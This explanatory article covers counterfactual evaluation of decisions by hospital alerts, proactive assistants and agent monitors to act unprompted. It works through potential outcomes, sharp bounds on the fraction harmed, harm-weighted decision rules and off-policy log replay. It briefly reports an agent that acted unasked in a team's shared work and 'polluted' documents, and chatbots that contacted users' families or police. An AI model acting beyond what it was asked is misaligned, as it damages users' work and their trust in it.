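# Counterfactual evaluation of AI decisions to act: how to measure errors of starting when the action is itself the harm

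## Why an action hides the evidence about whether it was needed

An initiation decision is an AI system's choice between staying silent and taking an action nobody has requested at that moment. The action may be an alarm, a message, an interruption of another program or a call to somebody outside the conversation. The system, or whoever set its threshold, has to judge whether the situation calls for it. Counterfactual evaluation grades such choices by comparing what happened with what would have happened under the other option. The comparison is hard because acting changes what happens next, so nobody can observe what would have happened without the action, which is the evidence of whether it was needed.

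Hospitals run early warning systems that compute a patient's risk from routinely measured vital signs and call a clinician when the patient seems to be deteriorating. If the clinician gives treatment and the patient is well the next day, the alert may have saved the patient, or the patient might have been well without it.

The same question now arises with consumer assistants at home. OpenAI's *Introducing dots*, published on 29 September 2026, presented always-on agents that can work on their own, and OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* extended them to Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December. A dot might notice that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, check the shop's price-match policy and offer to start a refund request. The owner may have been about to notice the price drop too.

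When a language model carries out a task over many steps as a software agent, a monitor can interrupt it. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to read an agent's run in progress and predict whether it would fail. When the predicted chance of failure passed a threshold (60% unless stated otherwise), the system either undid the agent's last step and let it try again, or kept the step and added a warning.

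Some systems speak first without making an initiation decision. *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of the field by Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), excludes timers that the user set in advance, because the rule has already fixed the moment, and escalations that a protocol makes compulsory, because silence was never an option. A system that can choose to say nothing now can still speak in ten minutes, and the survey counts that possibility as part of the value of waiting. So "without the alert" has to mean everything that would have followed, including a later alert and the nurse who spots the problem on the evening round.

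### Two outcomes, one of them visible

Statisticians describe the difficulty in terms of potential outcomes. Each case has two of them, one for how things turn out if the system acts and one for how they turn out if it stays silent (the no-action outcome). Only one of the two ever happens. If an outcome can only be good or bad, there are four kinds of case:

| Kind of case | Outcome after silence | Outcome after acting | What acting amounts to |
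|---|---|---|---|
| Fine either way | Good | Good | Needless action |
| Bad either way | Bad | Bad | No help, though the trouble was real |
| Rescue | Bad | Good | Needed action |
| Outcome harm | Good | Bad | Needless action that does damage |

Other papers use different names for the same four groups. Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, call them "always survivors", "never survivors", "responders" and "the harmed". Vasudev and colleagues call a rescue a "recovery" and an outcome harm a "disruption".

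A needless action is one taken when things would have gone well without it. This includes cases where the outcome is good either way and outcome harms, where acting turns a good outcome into a bad one. A missed action is a failure to act in a rescue case, where acting would have prevented a bad outcome. Koch and Imai discuss a loss function, a formula that assigns a penalty to each error. Its false positive, treating a patient who would have survived untreated, exactly matches a needless action. Its false negative is broader than a missed action because it counts every untreated patient who dies, including those whom treatment could not have saved.

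When the system acts and the outcome is good, the case may have been a rescue or may have been fine without the action, and the outcome alone doesn't show which. If the outcome is bad, the action may have caused it, or it may have been bad either way. When the system stays silent, a good outcome could mean that the case was fine either way or that acting would have made the outcome bad. A bad outcome after silence could mean that the case was bad either way or that the system missed a rescue.

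Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, describes a hypothetical population in which 20% of patients live whether or not they are treated, 40% live only with treatment, 20% live only without it, and 20% die either way. If doctors treat everyone, 60% survive, but a third of those survivors didn't need the treatment. Of the 40% who die, half die because of it. A doctor who looks only at who lived and who died can't tell which survivors needed the treatment or which deaths it caused.

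To judge whether an action was needless, an evaluator needs to know only what would have happened without it. The evaluator can observe that outcome only when the system does not act, so it is missing for every action the evaluator has to judge.

If a test asks for 17 times 24, the key is 408 whether the model answers correctly, answers wrongly or refuses. Similarly, reading an X-ray does not change whether a tumour is there. Examiners can write the key for such tasks beforehand and reuse it for the next model. An alert about a patient's next twelve hours has no such key, because the alert is meant to prevent the event it predicts.

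*The early warning paradox* (Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) describes how this affects the training of new hospital alerts. Developers usually train the models for these alerts on old records, using patients who came to harm as the examples to detect and the others as "controls". If an existing alert saved a patient from harm, that patient counts as a control. The new model may then learn to identify patients who will deteriorate regardless of care, rather than those whom prompt care would help.

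When an assistant stays silent, it can be just as hard to tell whether action was needed. In a hospital, somebody will usually record that a patient collapsed without an alert, but if an assistant says nothing about a rising internet bill, often nobody records anything. Tang and colleagues call this selective feedback: the system can see when a user rejects a poor suggestion, but after silence it cannot observe whether the user needed help. A system that learns only from acceptances will drift towards moments when people say yes easily, and may overlook people who would have benefited.

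### What the act costs by itself

Every action, even a rescue, does some direct harm, meaning harm to the person whatever the outcome. An alert, for example, wakes somebody up, sends a nurse across the ward, frightens a family, or leads to a blood test. Direct harm is different from outcome harm, which occurs only in cases where the action turns a good outcome into a bad one.

Tang and colleagues count several such harms in their account of an assistant's value, including interruption, the burden of answering questions, and lost privacy. In a study of 30 students and working professionals, *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) found a 26.7% willingness to accept correct help that competed with a task already under way. The figure was 97.8% for help that the agent prepared while the user slept, even if the result needed revision in the morning. These figures measure willingness in a small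 group, not minutes lost, so they are better evidence that poorly timed help does harm than of how much harm it does. One participant saw no major harm in the end, so the case would have been a success in a record of outcomes alone, but the participant trusted the agent less because it had handled things differently from the request.

Whether an effect counts as a direct cost or an outcome harm depends on which outcome the evaluator has chosen. A worker interviewed for *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) described an agent that acted unasked in a team's shared work. It found a bug in a way the worker thought no human would have tried, but it also "polluted" documents when it misread the situation. The cluttered documents are a direct cost if the outcome is whether the project succeeds, and an outcome harm if it is whether the documents are accurate. Either choice is valid, but the evaluator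 has to make it before counting begins.

Logs often don't record the direct harm of an action. A hospital system may store the time of the alert, the vital signs and whether the patient went to intensive care, but not the patient's fright or the fact that the nurse left another patient to respond. Even a complete record of these harms would not show whether they were justified, because that depends on what would have happened without the action. Twenty minutes of a nurse's time is justified if the patient was about to collapse, but wasted if the patient was fine.

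Koch and Imai's bail example shows how thoroughly an action can hide whether it was needed. A judge may release an arrested person, impose supervision or order detention until trial. For simplicity, Koch and Imai assume that detention prevents any new crime. Everyone detained then has a good outcome, whether or not they would have offended if released, and all of them bear the harm of detention. A court that looked only at outcomes among detained people would count every detention as a success.

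The loss function with the false positives described above keeps these prices apart. Write D = 1 if the decision-maker acts and D = 0 if not, and Y(0) = 1 if things would go well without action and Y(0) = 0 if they would go badly. The loss for one case, in simplified notation, is

loss = a(1 − D)(1 − Y(0)) + bD·Y(0) + cD

where a is the price of staying silent before a bad outcome, b the price of a needless action, and c the direct cost of any action. Designers of assistants work with similar quantities. *PRISM* (2026), a method for deciding when an assistant should speak, compares the predicted chance that the user will accept help with a threshold that depends on the estimated need and on the relative costs of false alarms and misses. A designer can write such prices down in advance. Multiplying b by the number of needless actions is harder, because D·Y(0) is a product of something the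 log contains and something it lacks precisely when D = 1.

### One log, two worlds

Suppose a hospital system raises alerts on 1,000 patients and the staff respond to each. Without the alert, 300 of the patients would deteriorate. Acting saves 200 of these but not the other 100. Of the 700 who would have been fine, acting harms 20, say through a drug reaction, and makes no difference to the other 680.

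The log contains 120 bad outcomes, from the 100 patients nobody could save and the 20 the response harmed. The other 880 patients did well. Scoring each alert by whether the patient deteriorated gives 120 correct alerts and 880 false ones, but only 700 alerts were needless. This method counts the 200 rescues as false alarms, and it counts the 20 harmed patients as correct alerts because they deteriorated after the warning.

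The second mistake is worse because more harmful care raises the score. If the staff switched to a worse drug that harmed 60 patients instead of 20, the log would show 160 bad outcomes, and the share of "correct" alerts would rise from 12% to 16%. Better care would lower that share. If the response saved all 300 and harmed nobody, all 1,000 alerts would count as false. Logan Ellis and colleagues similarly argue that an ideal warning system would show a negative association with death in old records.

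Even an analyst who understood all this could not correct the 880 downwards from the log alone. In a second world where the response changes nothing for anyone, 120 patients deteriorate and 880 stay well, just as they would have without the alert.

| Among 1,000 alerted patients | Alerts help and sometimes harm | Alerts change nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Fine either way | 680 | 880 |
| Bad either way | 100 | 120 |
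| Rescue | 200 | 0 |
| Outcome harm | 20 | 0 |
| Good outcomes in the log | 880 | 880 |
| Bad outcomes in the log | 120 | 120 |
| Needless alerts | 700 | 880 |

The naive reader's figure of 880 is right if alerts change nothing, but 180 too high if they help and sometimes harm. Both logs can be identical, including the vital signs and times, so fitting a better model to the same rows would not distinguish the two cases. An evaluator needs outside information about what happens to such patients without an alert.

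Whether the nursing time is well spent depends on the same missing number. If each response takes 20 minutes of nursing, both hospitals spend about 333 hours. Where alerts help, deteriorations fall from 300 to 120, which works out to less than two hours for each one avoided on balance. Where alerts change nothing, the same hours achieve nothing. The fall of 180 is a net figure, 200 rescues less 20 harms, and would look identical if the response had saved 180 patients and harmed none. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) gives a similar example of two treatments with the same survival rate, only one of which kills patients who would have lived without it.

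The monitor for software agents is an example of this problem. On unseen tasks, its AUROC was 0.94. AUROC measures how reliably the monitor ranks failing runs above successful ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Yet on questions that require several steps of research, one agent succeeded 64% of the time without the monitor and at best 38.5% of the time with it. Vasudev and colleagues could see the loss because they ran the same tasks both ways. A log of the interrupted runs alone would have shown many failures, as one would expect if the monitor were accurate.

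Researchers use very different methods to study the missing outcome. Theorists work out what could be learned from any data about who was harmed, and statisticians replay old logs under new decision rules. Hospital researchers score alerts against patient records or ask clinicians which alerts were justified. Some hospitals run a system in silent mode, recording when it would have acted without letting it act. Other researchers use alert thresholds, or alerts that nobody answered, as natural experiments. In trials, researchers withhold alerts at random, or randomise whether a person receives each prompt during the day. Engineers can restart a software agent from the same state and run it with and without the interruption. For assistants not yet studied in any of these ways, the evidence comes from benchmarks, simulated users and people's own reports. For chatbots that contact a user's family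 or the police, the evidence is mostly case reports.

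## What theory says can be known about who was harmed

Suppose a hospital could run an ideal trial of its early warning system with a million patients. Whenever the system flags a patient, staff see the alert only if a coin lands heads, and they respond to every alert they see. Outcomes are good for 80% of patients whose alerts are hidden and 84% of those whose alerts are shown. The hospital then knows that showing alerts raises the share of good outcomes by four percentage points, but the share of patients harmed by the alerts could still be anywhere from zero to about one in six.

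To see why, write Y0 and Y1 for a patient's outcomes after silence and after action, with 1 for good and 0 for bad. The good outcomes in each half of the trial mix two of the four kinds of case:

P(Y0 = 1) = fine either way + outcome harms

P(Y1 = 1) = fine either way + rescues

Subtracting one line from the other shows that the average effect is rescues minus outcome harms. An average effect of four percentage points could mean 4 rescues and no harms per 100 patients, or 20 rescues and 16 harms. The two lines, plus the fact that the four kinds of case add up to 100%, give three equations for four unknown shares, and a larger trial doesn't add another equation.

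The equations do set limits:

max(0, P(Y0 = 1) − P(Y1 = 1)) ≤ fraction harmed ≤ min(P(Y0 = 1), P(Y1 = 0))

If good outcomes are less common when the system acts than when it stays silent, acting must have harmed at least a share of people equal to the difference. An outcome harm requires that the same person would have a good outcome after silence and a bad one after action, so the share harmed can't exceed the rate of either outcome. In the hospital's trial, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is 16%, the smaller of the two rates (80% and 16%).

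| Share of flagged patients | If harm is as low as possible | If harm is as high as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Fine either way | 80% | 64% |
| Bad either way | 16% | 0% |
| Rescue | 4% | 20% |
| Outcome harm | 0% | 16% |
| Needless if the system alerts on all | 80% | 80% |

The last row is the same in both columns because the silent half of the trial shows directly how many flagged patients do well without an alert. So a good trial reveals how many alerts are needless, but not how many of those did damage and how many only wasted somebody's time.

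*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) proves that data can determine the fraction of people harmed only in degenerate cases, where people with the same recorded characteristics are all certain to have the same outcome under at least one of the two options. An evaluator can assume that alerts never turn a good outcome into a bad one, which makes the fraction zero, but no trial can confirm that assumption. Software agents are a partial exception, because engineers can run the same task under both options.

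### Narrowing the range with patient characteristics

Suppose the hospital also recorded who was frail on admission. Per 1,000 flagged patients, 200 are frail and 800 are steady.

| Group | Good outcomes after silence | Good outcomes after an alert | Patients harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frail (200) | 20 | 100 | 0 to 20 |
| Steady (800) | 780 | 740 | 40 to 60 |
| All (1,000) | 800 | 840 | 40 to 80 |

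The totals are the same 80% and 84% as before, but the range for the fraction harmed has shrunk from 0–16% to 4–8%. The lower limit rises because steady patients do worse on average when the staff respond, a loss that the gain among frail patients had offset in the totals. The upper limit falls because only 20 frail patients would have done well after silence, so alerts could harm at most 20 of them.

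Kallus gives the general version. Let X stand for everything recorded about a person beforehand, and let μ0(X) and μ1(X) be the chance of a good outcome after silence and after action for people with those characteristics. Then

lower limit = average over X of max(0, μ0(X) − μ1(X))

upper limit = average over X of min(μ0(X), 1 − μ1(X))

These limits are "sharp", meaning that no analysis of the same data can justify a narrower range without further assumptions. In one of Kallus's simulations, the range is 0–50% when the characteristics predict nothing and narrows to a single value, 25%, as they become more predictive.

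In practice an analyst has to estimate μ0 and μ1. Putting a prediction model's output straight into the two formulas would pass the model's errors into the limits, so Kallus instead gives each person a score, which is the prediction corrected by the gap between it and what happened. The correction carries more weight when the person received an option that people like them rarely receive. (The chance of receiving it is called the propensity.) The analyst splits the data into several parts and scores each part with models fitted on the others. The average score estimates the limit, and the spread of the scores gives a confidence interval.

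In large samples, this method gives the right limits if either the propensities or the predicted outcomes are right, provided the analyst has also sorted people correctly. For the lower limit, this means separating the groups that acting helps on average from those it makes worse off. If the sorting is wrong, the range is too wide but still contains the true value. In a randomised trial, random assignment fixes the propensities, so a poor prediction model mostly makes the limits less precise.

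Kallus tried the method on a French experiment with unemployed people, who received standard benefits, publicly run counselling or privately run counselling. The outcome was finding work within six months. Moving people from private to public counselling had a slightly positive average effect. Without background characteristics, the lower limit on the fraction harmed by that move was zero. When those characteristics were included, both the lower limit and the bottom of its confidence interval were above zero, so the move must have kept some people from finding work they would otherwise have found. The analysis can't be used to identify those people, but it can be used to describe the groups that did worse on average.

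The choice people would make for themselves can also serve as a characteristic. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2024) reworks an invented example by Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl in which a treatment lowers deaths among men by 28 percentage points. From the trial alone, the treatment might harm no one. Adding records of men who chose freely shows that it raises the death rate by 70 points among the 30% who would have avoided it and lowers the rate by 70 points among the rest. It therefore kills 21% of all the men, who would otherwise have lived. The exact figure depends on a very odd population, in which everybody who avoided treatment would have died of it and everybody who chose it would have died without it. Still, the method could be useful for an alert whose only effect is to summon a doctor, where the characteristic would be whether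 the nurse would have called one anyway.

*Trust Me, I'm a Doctor?* (2026) interprets the same limits without relying on this sense of harm, as limits on how much better an individual doctor could do than "treat everybody". In the first version of the hospital trial, perfect selection could add 0 to 16 percentage points to the 84% that comes from alerting on everyone.

### Harm compared with what

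In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson turn a definition from moral philosophy into a formula. An action harms a person if the person would have been better off without it. To apply this, the evaluator names a default action, meaning whatever would have happened instead, and a utility U, a number for how good each result is for the person. The harm of an action a that led to outcome y is then

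harm = sum over y* of P(default would have led to y*, given what happened) × max(0, U(default, y*) − U(a, y))

The "max" means that only worlds in which the person would have been better off count as harm. Benefit is defined the same way for worlds in which the person would have been worse off. Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the ordinary difference in expected utility, so the definition splits the average effect into two parts without changing it.

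Richens and colleagues compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive in total. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so its survival rate is the same. But treatment 1 saves 30% of patients who would have died untreated and harms none, while treatment 2 saves 40% and kills 10% who would have recovered untreated. Richens and colleagues argue that doctors prefer treatment 1 and that a measure based on survival rates alone can't explain why.

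The example works because it states how each drug acts. A trial of either drug would find 50% survival without treatment and 80% with it, which shows only that the drug harms between 0% and 20% of patients. Telling the drugs apart requires a causal model, based on known or assumed biology. Richens and colleagues accept this and suggest using the upper limit when no such model is available. This is cautious, but it would count treatment 1 as harming up to 20% of patients when it harms none.

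They also build harm into decisions by subtracting λ times the harm from the person's utility. With λ = 1, an action has to bring two units of benefit for every unit of harm. In one example, an AI assistant manages an $80 investment for a user called Alice. It can scale the investment up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that is certain to add $10. If the assistant penalises variability in her returns, it never picks the sure gain and may cancel the investment, because it treats swings in the market as if it had caused them. It never lowers her expected return if it penalises only the harm it causes.

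Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any objective based only on actions and outcomes will favour needlessly harmful actions after some change in the environment, even if the system retrains. The result covers objectives learned from user feedback. The theorem shows that such changes exist, but not how often they happen.

The choice of default matters a great deal for an initiation decision. If the default is silence, staying silent can never count as harm, because the formula then compares silence with itself. Richens and colleagues think this is right for a bystander who doesn't treat a stranger, but wrong for a doctor who withholds the standard treatment. In their view, the person asking whether there was harm has to specify the default. Silence is a reasonable default for an assistant that never offered to watch television prices, but it is much harder to justify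 for a hospital that has monitored its patients with alerts for years.

Given the hospital's 80% and 84%, the alerts harm between 0% and 16% of patients if silence is the default. If alerts are the default, switching them off harms everyone they rescue, which is between 4% and 20% of patients. Suppose each harm counts twice as much as each rescue. A hospital that starts from silence should then stay silent if the alerts harm more than 4% of patients, while a hospital that already has the alerts should keep them whatever that fraction is. Two hospitals with identical patients and values could therefore reach opposite decisions because only one of them already used alerts.

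*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines harm as cases where the action that does better on average does worse for the individual. Using averages to set the comparison removes a judgement call, but a small shift in the averages can change whose losses count. If alerts went from slightly helpful to slightly unhelpful on average, the definition would include patients harmed by not getting an alert instead of patients harmed by getting one.

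### Should a harm outweigh a missed rescue?

People who want harm to count for more appeal to the medical maxim "first, do no harm". On this view, killing a patient with a drug is worse than failing to save one by withholding it. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, describe an alternative they call interventionist, in which a decision is harmful if its expected result, given what is known about the patient, is worse than that of the other option. They say they promote neither approach, but most of their objections are to counting individual harms.

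Their bluntest objection is that more people will die. A rule that only minimises deaths will generally save more lives than one that also limits how many people the treatment may kill. Suppose the hospital's alerts rescue 14% of patients and harm 10%. If each harm counts twice as much as a rescue, the hospital should turn the alerts off, and four more patients in every hundred will have bad outcomes.

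Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) make the same objection in *Russian roulette*, using two guns. One kills with probability 1/6 and the other with probability 1/7, so anyone forced to play should switch from the first to the second. If the two results are independent, switching has a 6/42 chance of saving a player who would have died and a 5/42 chance of killing one who would have lived. If each death caused counts as twice as bad as each death prevented is good, the rule recommends keeping the deadlier gun.

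Gelman and Mikhaeil allow that the extra weight may sometimes be justified. They compare the guns with two snakebite antidotes, one of which fails in the 1/6 of people with a certain genetic condition and the other in the 1/7 with a different, unrelated condition. The probabilities are the same as for the guns, but switching antidotes would kill particular people whom the old one would have saved, so some reluctance to switch makes more sense. For the guns, they propose first working out each person's chance of survival under each option, then applying the extra weight only to the difference between those chances, which favors the safer gun. Alerts could resemble either case. A patient with an undiagnosed drug allergy is like a snakebite victim with one of the genetic conditions, whereas a patient who is harmed because a tired nurse happened to answer the alert is closer to the roulette player.

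Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) defend the extra weight in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*. They prove that preferences of this kind satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice as long as they range over both potential outcomes, including the one that never happens. Contradictions appear when someone reads the same preferences as being only about what happened. They also show that the remedy for the guns is ambiguous. Two ways of writing the same utility are equivalent when every outcome is simply life or death, but they give opposite recommendations once probabilities replace the outcomes.

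To show that the roulette verdict can be sensible, Koch and colleagues apply its numbers to a courtroom. After release, 5/6 of arrested people avoid rearrest, and after cash bail 6/7 do. If the outcomes are independent, bail prevents rearrest for about 14% of people and causes it for about 12%. A judge might reasonably choose release. But bail also burdens everyone who faces it, and Koch and colleagues point out that release can be the better choice under an ordinary utility function that counts this burden. The courtroom example is therefore weak evidence for weighting harms more heavily. Their proof does show that a harm-averse hospital isn't contradicting itself, but not that the extra bad outcomes are worth accepting.

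Sarvet and Stensrud object that no patient ever learns which of the four kinds of case they were, so no one can score a policy by direct observation. They add that there is no direct evidence that people come in fixed kinds at all. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) answers the second objection by treating harm as an event that can happen partly by chance, which doesn't require a fixed type of patient whom the treatment always harms. The first objection remains, but limits on the fraction harmed are sometimes enough to decide whether to treat. In one of the paper's examples, a rule that gives harm a weight of 2 justifies treatment even though the fraction harmed could be anything from 0% to 12%.

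The same calculation for the hospital shows how much the frailty record is worth. The harm weight here is the number of rescues needed to offset one outcome harm.

| Policy | Fraction harmed | Better than silence for certain | Worse than silence for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert on everyone, frailty unknown | 0–16% | Weight below 1.25 | Never |
| Alert on everyone, frailty known | 4–8% | Weight below 1.5 | Weight above 2 |
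| Alert on frail patients only | 0–2% | Weight below 5 | Never |

Alerting only on frail patients also gives 880 good outcomes per 1,000, compared with 840 for alerting on everyone, so a hospital that cares only about averages would choose it too. This fits a result in Sarvet and Stensrud's rejoinder that both sides detect harm in exactly the same situations when they use all the same data. They can still disagree about what to do when a group benefits on average but some of its members may be harmed.

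The hospital needs a further principle when the limits leave the answer open, and reasonable principles conflict. At a weight of 1.6, alerting on everyone with frailty known could be worth anything from a gain of 1.6 rescues per 100 patients to a loss of 0.8. A hospital that wants to avoid the worst possible result stays silent, while one that wants to minimise its largest possible regret sends the alerts. Sarvet and Stensrud consider this extra choice a serious drawback because more data won't remove it.

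Koch and Imai proved earlier that the expected value of a counterfactual utility can be determined from data only if the utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each potential outcome. A penalty for needless actions meets this condition because it depends on Y0 alone, but an extra penalty for outcome harms does not, because it depends on Y0 and Y1 together. When there are only two options, any utility that meets the condition ranks policies exactly as some ordinary utility would. So when the choice is between acting and silence, the two camps can disagree only about utilities whose expected value no trial can fully determine.

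With more options a different problem appears. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, invent three ways of handling latent tuberculosis.

| Treatment | Results |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die, 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 get extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, 1/2 are cured with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 get multidrug-resistant tuberculosis, 1/6 are cured without side effects |

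The outcomes are ranked from worst to best as death, extensive resistance, multidrug resistance, latent disease, cure with side effects and cure without. Strong antibiotics are better than no treatment for at least half of patients, and weak antibiotics are better than strong ones for at least half. Yet going untreated is better than taking weak antibiotics for at least two-thirds. A hospital that started with no treatment and switched whenever a new treatment helped at least as many patients as it harmed would adopt strong antibiotics, then weak ones, and end up worse off by its own test than when it started.

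The cycle arises from counting people without weighing what happens to each, so escaping death counts the same as escaping nausea. Expected utility avoids the cycle but requires someone to assign numbers to the outcomes, and Sawant and Stensrud show that suitable numbers can produce any ranking of the three treatments. Richens and colleagues' measure weighs the size of each loss and gives every option one score against a fixed default, so it can't produce a cycle either, unless the default moves with each change of practice. Koch and colleagues reply that comparing all three treatments together also gives a consistent ranking, though adding a fourth could change the order of the first three.

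This affects an assistant that can say nothing, wait, message its user or contact a relative, but not a system that can only alert or stay silent and whose outcomes are either good or bad. The assistant's designers would have to choose a single default, and specify how bad each outcome is, before comparing any two of its options.

### Where the direct cost goes

Both approaches can include the direct harm of acting. In the ordinary approach, utility is the outcome minus the harm of acting, c, with a good outcome worth 1. Alerts raise the rate of good outcomes by four percentage points, so the hospital should alert if c is below 0.04. At that rate it sends 25 alerts for each extra good outcome, so that outcome has to outweigh the harm of 25 interruptions.

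In Richens and colleagues' formula the same price has a larger effect. A patient who would have been fine either way is now slightly worse off because of the alert, so the formula records a harm of c. It does the same for a patient who does badly either way. An outcome harm costs 1 + c, and only rescued patients escape the charge, provided c is below 1. Total expected harm is therefore

fraction harmed + c × (1 − fraction rescued)

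Suppose c = 0.01 and the alerts never turn a good outcome into a bad one. They rescue 4% of patients, for an average net gain of 0.03 per patient. The other 96% each bear a harm of 0.01, which averages 0.0096 across all patients. A hospital with λ above about 3 should switch the alerts off, although they have never made anyone's outcome worse. Anyone who reports a "fraction harmed" for such a system needs to say whether it counts c as a harm, since the fraction here is 96% if it does and 0% if it doesn't.

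## Replaying logs: what off-policy evaluation can and cannot recover

The two rates in the hospital example, 80% and 84%, came from a trial. Most developers have only a log of what their current system did, and they want to know how a different rule would have performed, such as one that lowers the alert threshold or makes an assistant speak up more often. Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate this from the log. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and "off-policy" means the data come from a different policy than the one being evaluated.

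Off-policy evaluation usually estimates an average. Parbhoo, Joshi and Doshi-Velez (2021) point out in *Generalizing Off-Policy Evaluation From a Causal Perspective For Sequential Decision-Making* that the standard methods predict whether new patients would do better under another policy, not whether a particular past patient would have. An average is enough to count needless actions, as it was in the trial, but not to identify them.

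### Reweighting a single decision

Suppose an assistant can message users about a phone bill that looks wrong. When the signs are borderline, it currently sends a message with probability 0.2. Out of 1,000 borderline users, it messages 200, and 30 of those complain. The developer wants to know how many would complain if it messaged all 1,000.

Each messaged user stands in for five users, because four others like them got silence purely by chance. So the estimate is 30 × 5 = 150 complaints per 1,000 users. This is inverse propensity weighting. Write x for the situation, a for the action in the log, R for the result, μ(a | x) for the old rule's probability of that action (the propensity) and π(a | x) for the new rule's. Then

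estimated average result = (1/N) × sum over cases of [π(a | x) / μ(a | x)] × R

The old rule takes action a in situation x with probability μ(a | x). Multiplying this by the weight π(a | x)/μ(a | x) leaves π(a | x), so each combination of situation and action counts as often as it would occur under the new rule. If the new rule always messages, users who were messaged get a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and users who were not messaged get a weight of 0.

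We can use the same log to estimate how many of those messages would be needless. Suppose 600 of the 800 users who got no message noticed the error and fixed it themselves. Replaying the log under a policy of never sending messages gives each of them a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, so about 750 of every 1,000 users would fix the error without a message, and messaging all 1,000 would send about 750 needless messages. This works only because the old rule left some of these users alone at random and somebody recorded what happened to them.

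With 30 complaints from 200 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 100 to 200 per 1,000. If the old rule had messaged only 1% of borderline users, the log would contain about ten messaged users, and each complaint would count as 100 complaints.

### Adding a prediction model

A developer could also fit a model that predicts complaints and skip the weights. The doubly robust estimator combines the two approaches, much as Kallus's scores did for the limits on harm. Each case gets the score

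model's prediction under the new rule + [π(a | x) / μ(a | x)] × (R − model's prediction for the action taken)

If the model predicts that 10% of messaged users complain, it predicts 100 complaints per 1,000 users under the new rule and 20 among the 200 people in the log. The log contains 30, so the correction adds (30 − 20) × 5 = 50, and the estimate is again 150. The table repeats the calculation for a correct model, which predicts 15%, and for a log that wrongly gives the propensity as 0.25.

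| Complaint model | Propensity in the log | Weights alone | Model alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (15%) | Right (0.2) | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Wrong (10%) | Right (0.2) | 150 | 100 | 150 |
| Right (15%) | Wrong (0.25) | 120 | 150 | 150 |
| Wrong (10%) | Wrong (0.25) | 120 | 100 | 140 |

The estimate is called doubly robust because it is right if either the model or the weights are right. A good model also reduces noise when users differ, because the weights multiply only the model's errors, not the whole result.

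This helps less when the two rules differ greatly. Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, notes that the doubly robust estimator still relies on the ratio of the two probabilities, so it also becomes very noisy when that ratio is extreme. Capping the weights reduces the noise but adds bias. With a cap of 3, the weights-alone estimate in the example would fall from 150 complaints to 90.

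### Actions the old rule never tried

If the old rule never messages borderline users, their propensity of being messaged is 0, and the log can't be used to estimate how many would complain if messaged. A program that doesn't check for this may still print zero complaints per 1,000, because it adds up weighted complaints over the messaged users and there are none.

Off-policy evaluation requires support, which means that the old rule sometimes took every action the new rule would take in the same situation. A fixed threshold rules this out on both sides. If a hospital alerts whenever the predicted risk is at least 60%, its log contains an alert for every patient at or above 60% and none for patients below. Nobody can use that log to work out what a 50% threshold would do for patients between 50% and 60%, or what a 70% threshold would do for those between 60% and 70%. Nobody can count the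 needless alerts either, because that requires patients above the threshold who got no alert. A doubly robust estimator will still produce a number for each of these, but the number is only its outcome model's extrapolation from patients on the other side of the threshold.

How much this matters depends on how often the two rules disagree. Suppose a new threshold changes the decision for 5% of patients, 80% of whom did well under the old one. If all of them did badly under the new threshold, the overall rate of good outcomes would fall by four percentage points, and if all of them did well, it would rise by one. Without further assumptions, a range like this always includes zero, so the log alone can't show that the change is an improvement.

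Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, reports a finding by Kilbertus and colleagues that using a fixed threshold may make later policies worse than they could have been. If the existing policy explores by sometimes accepting people of every kind, developers can learn the best policy from its data.

### Silences and probabilities that nobody logged

Sometimes the old rule did vary its actions, but the log recorded only some of them. If the assistant's log has a row for each message but none for the times it stayed silent, the developer can see that 200 messages drew 30 complaints, a rate of 15%. The developer can't see how many users the assistant decided not to message, or that three-quarters of them managed on their own.

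An assistant that runs all day is silent at almost every moment, so developers must decide what counts as a silence before they can log it. Tang and colleagues ask them to define the full series of decision opportunities in advance, for example as fixed slices of time, changes such as the arrival of a bill, or stages of a task. This choice changes what a propensity means. An assistant with a 0.2 chance of speaking when a bill arrives will usually stay silent about it, but one with a 0.2 chance of speaking every minute will almost certainly speak within the hour.

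If nobody stored the propensities, an analyst can estimate them from how often the system acted in similar situations. Any error in those estimates carries into the weights, as when the mistaken propensity of 0.25 in the table lowered the estimate from 150 complaints to 120.

### Reasons for acting that the log doesn't show

The examples so far assume that chance alone decided which of two similar users got a message. Suppose instead that support staff choose. Half of the 1,000 users are easy-going, and 5% of them would complain about a message. The other half are irritable, and 25% of them would complain. Messaging everybody would bring 150 complaints, as before. The staff can tell the groups apart by the tone of earlier phone calls, which the log doesn't include. They message 30% of the easy-going users and 10% of the irritable ones.

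They still send 200 messages, 150 to easy-going users and 50 to irritable ones, but now only about 20 people complain. The propensity still looks like 0.2, so the estimate for messaging everyone falls to 100. More data wouldn't help, because the estimate would converge to the wrong number.

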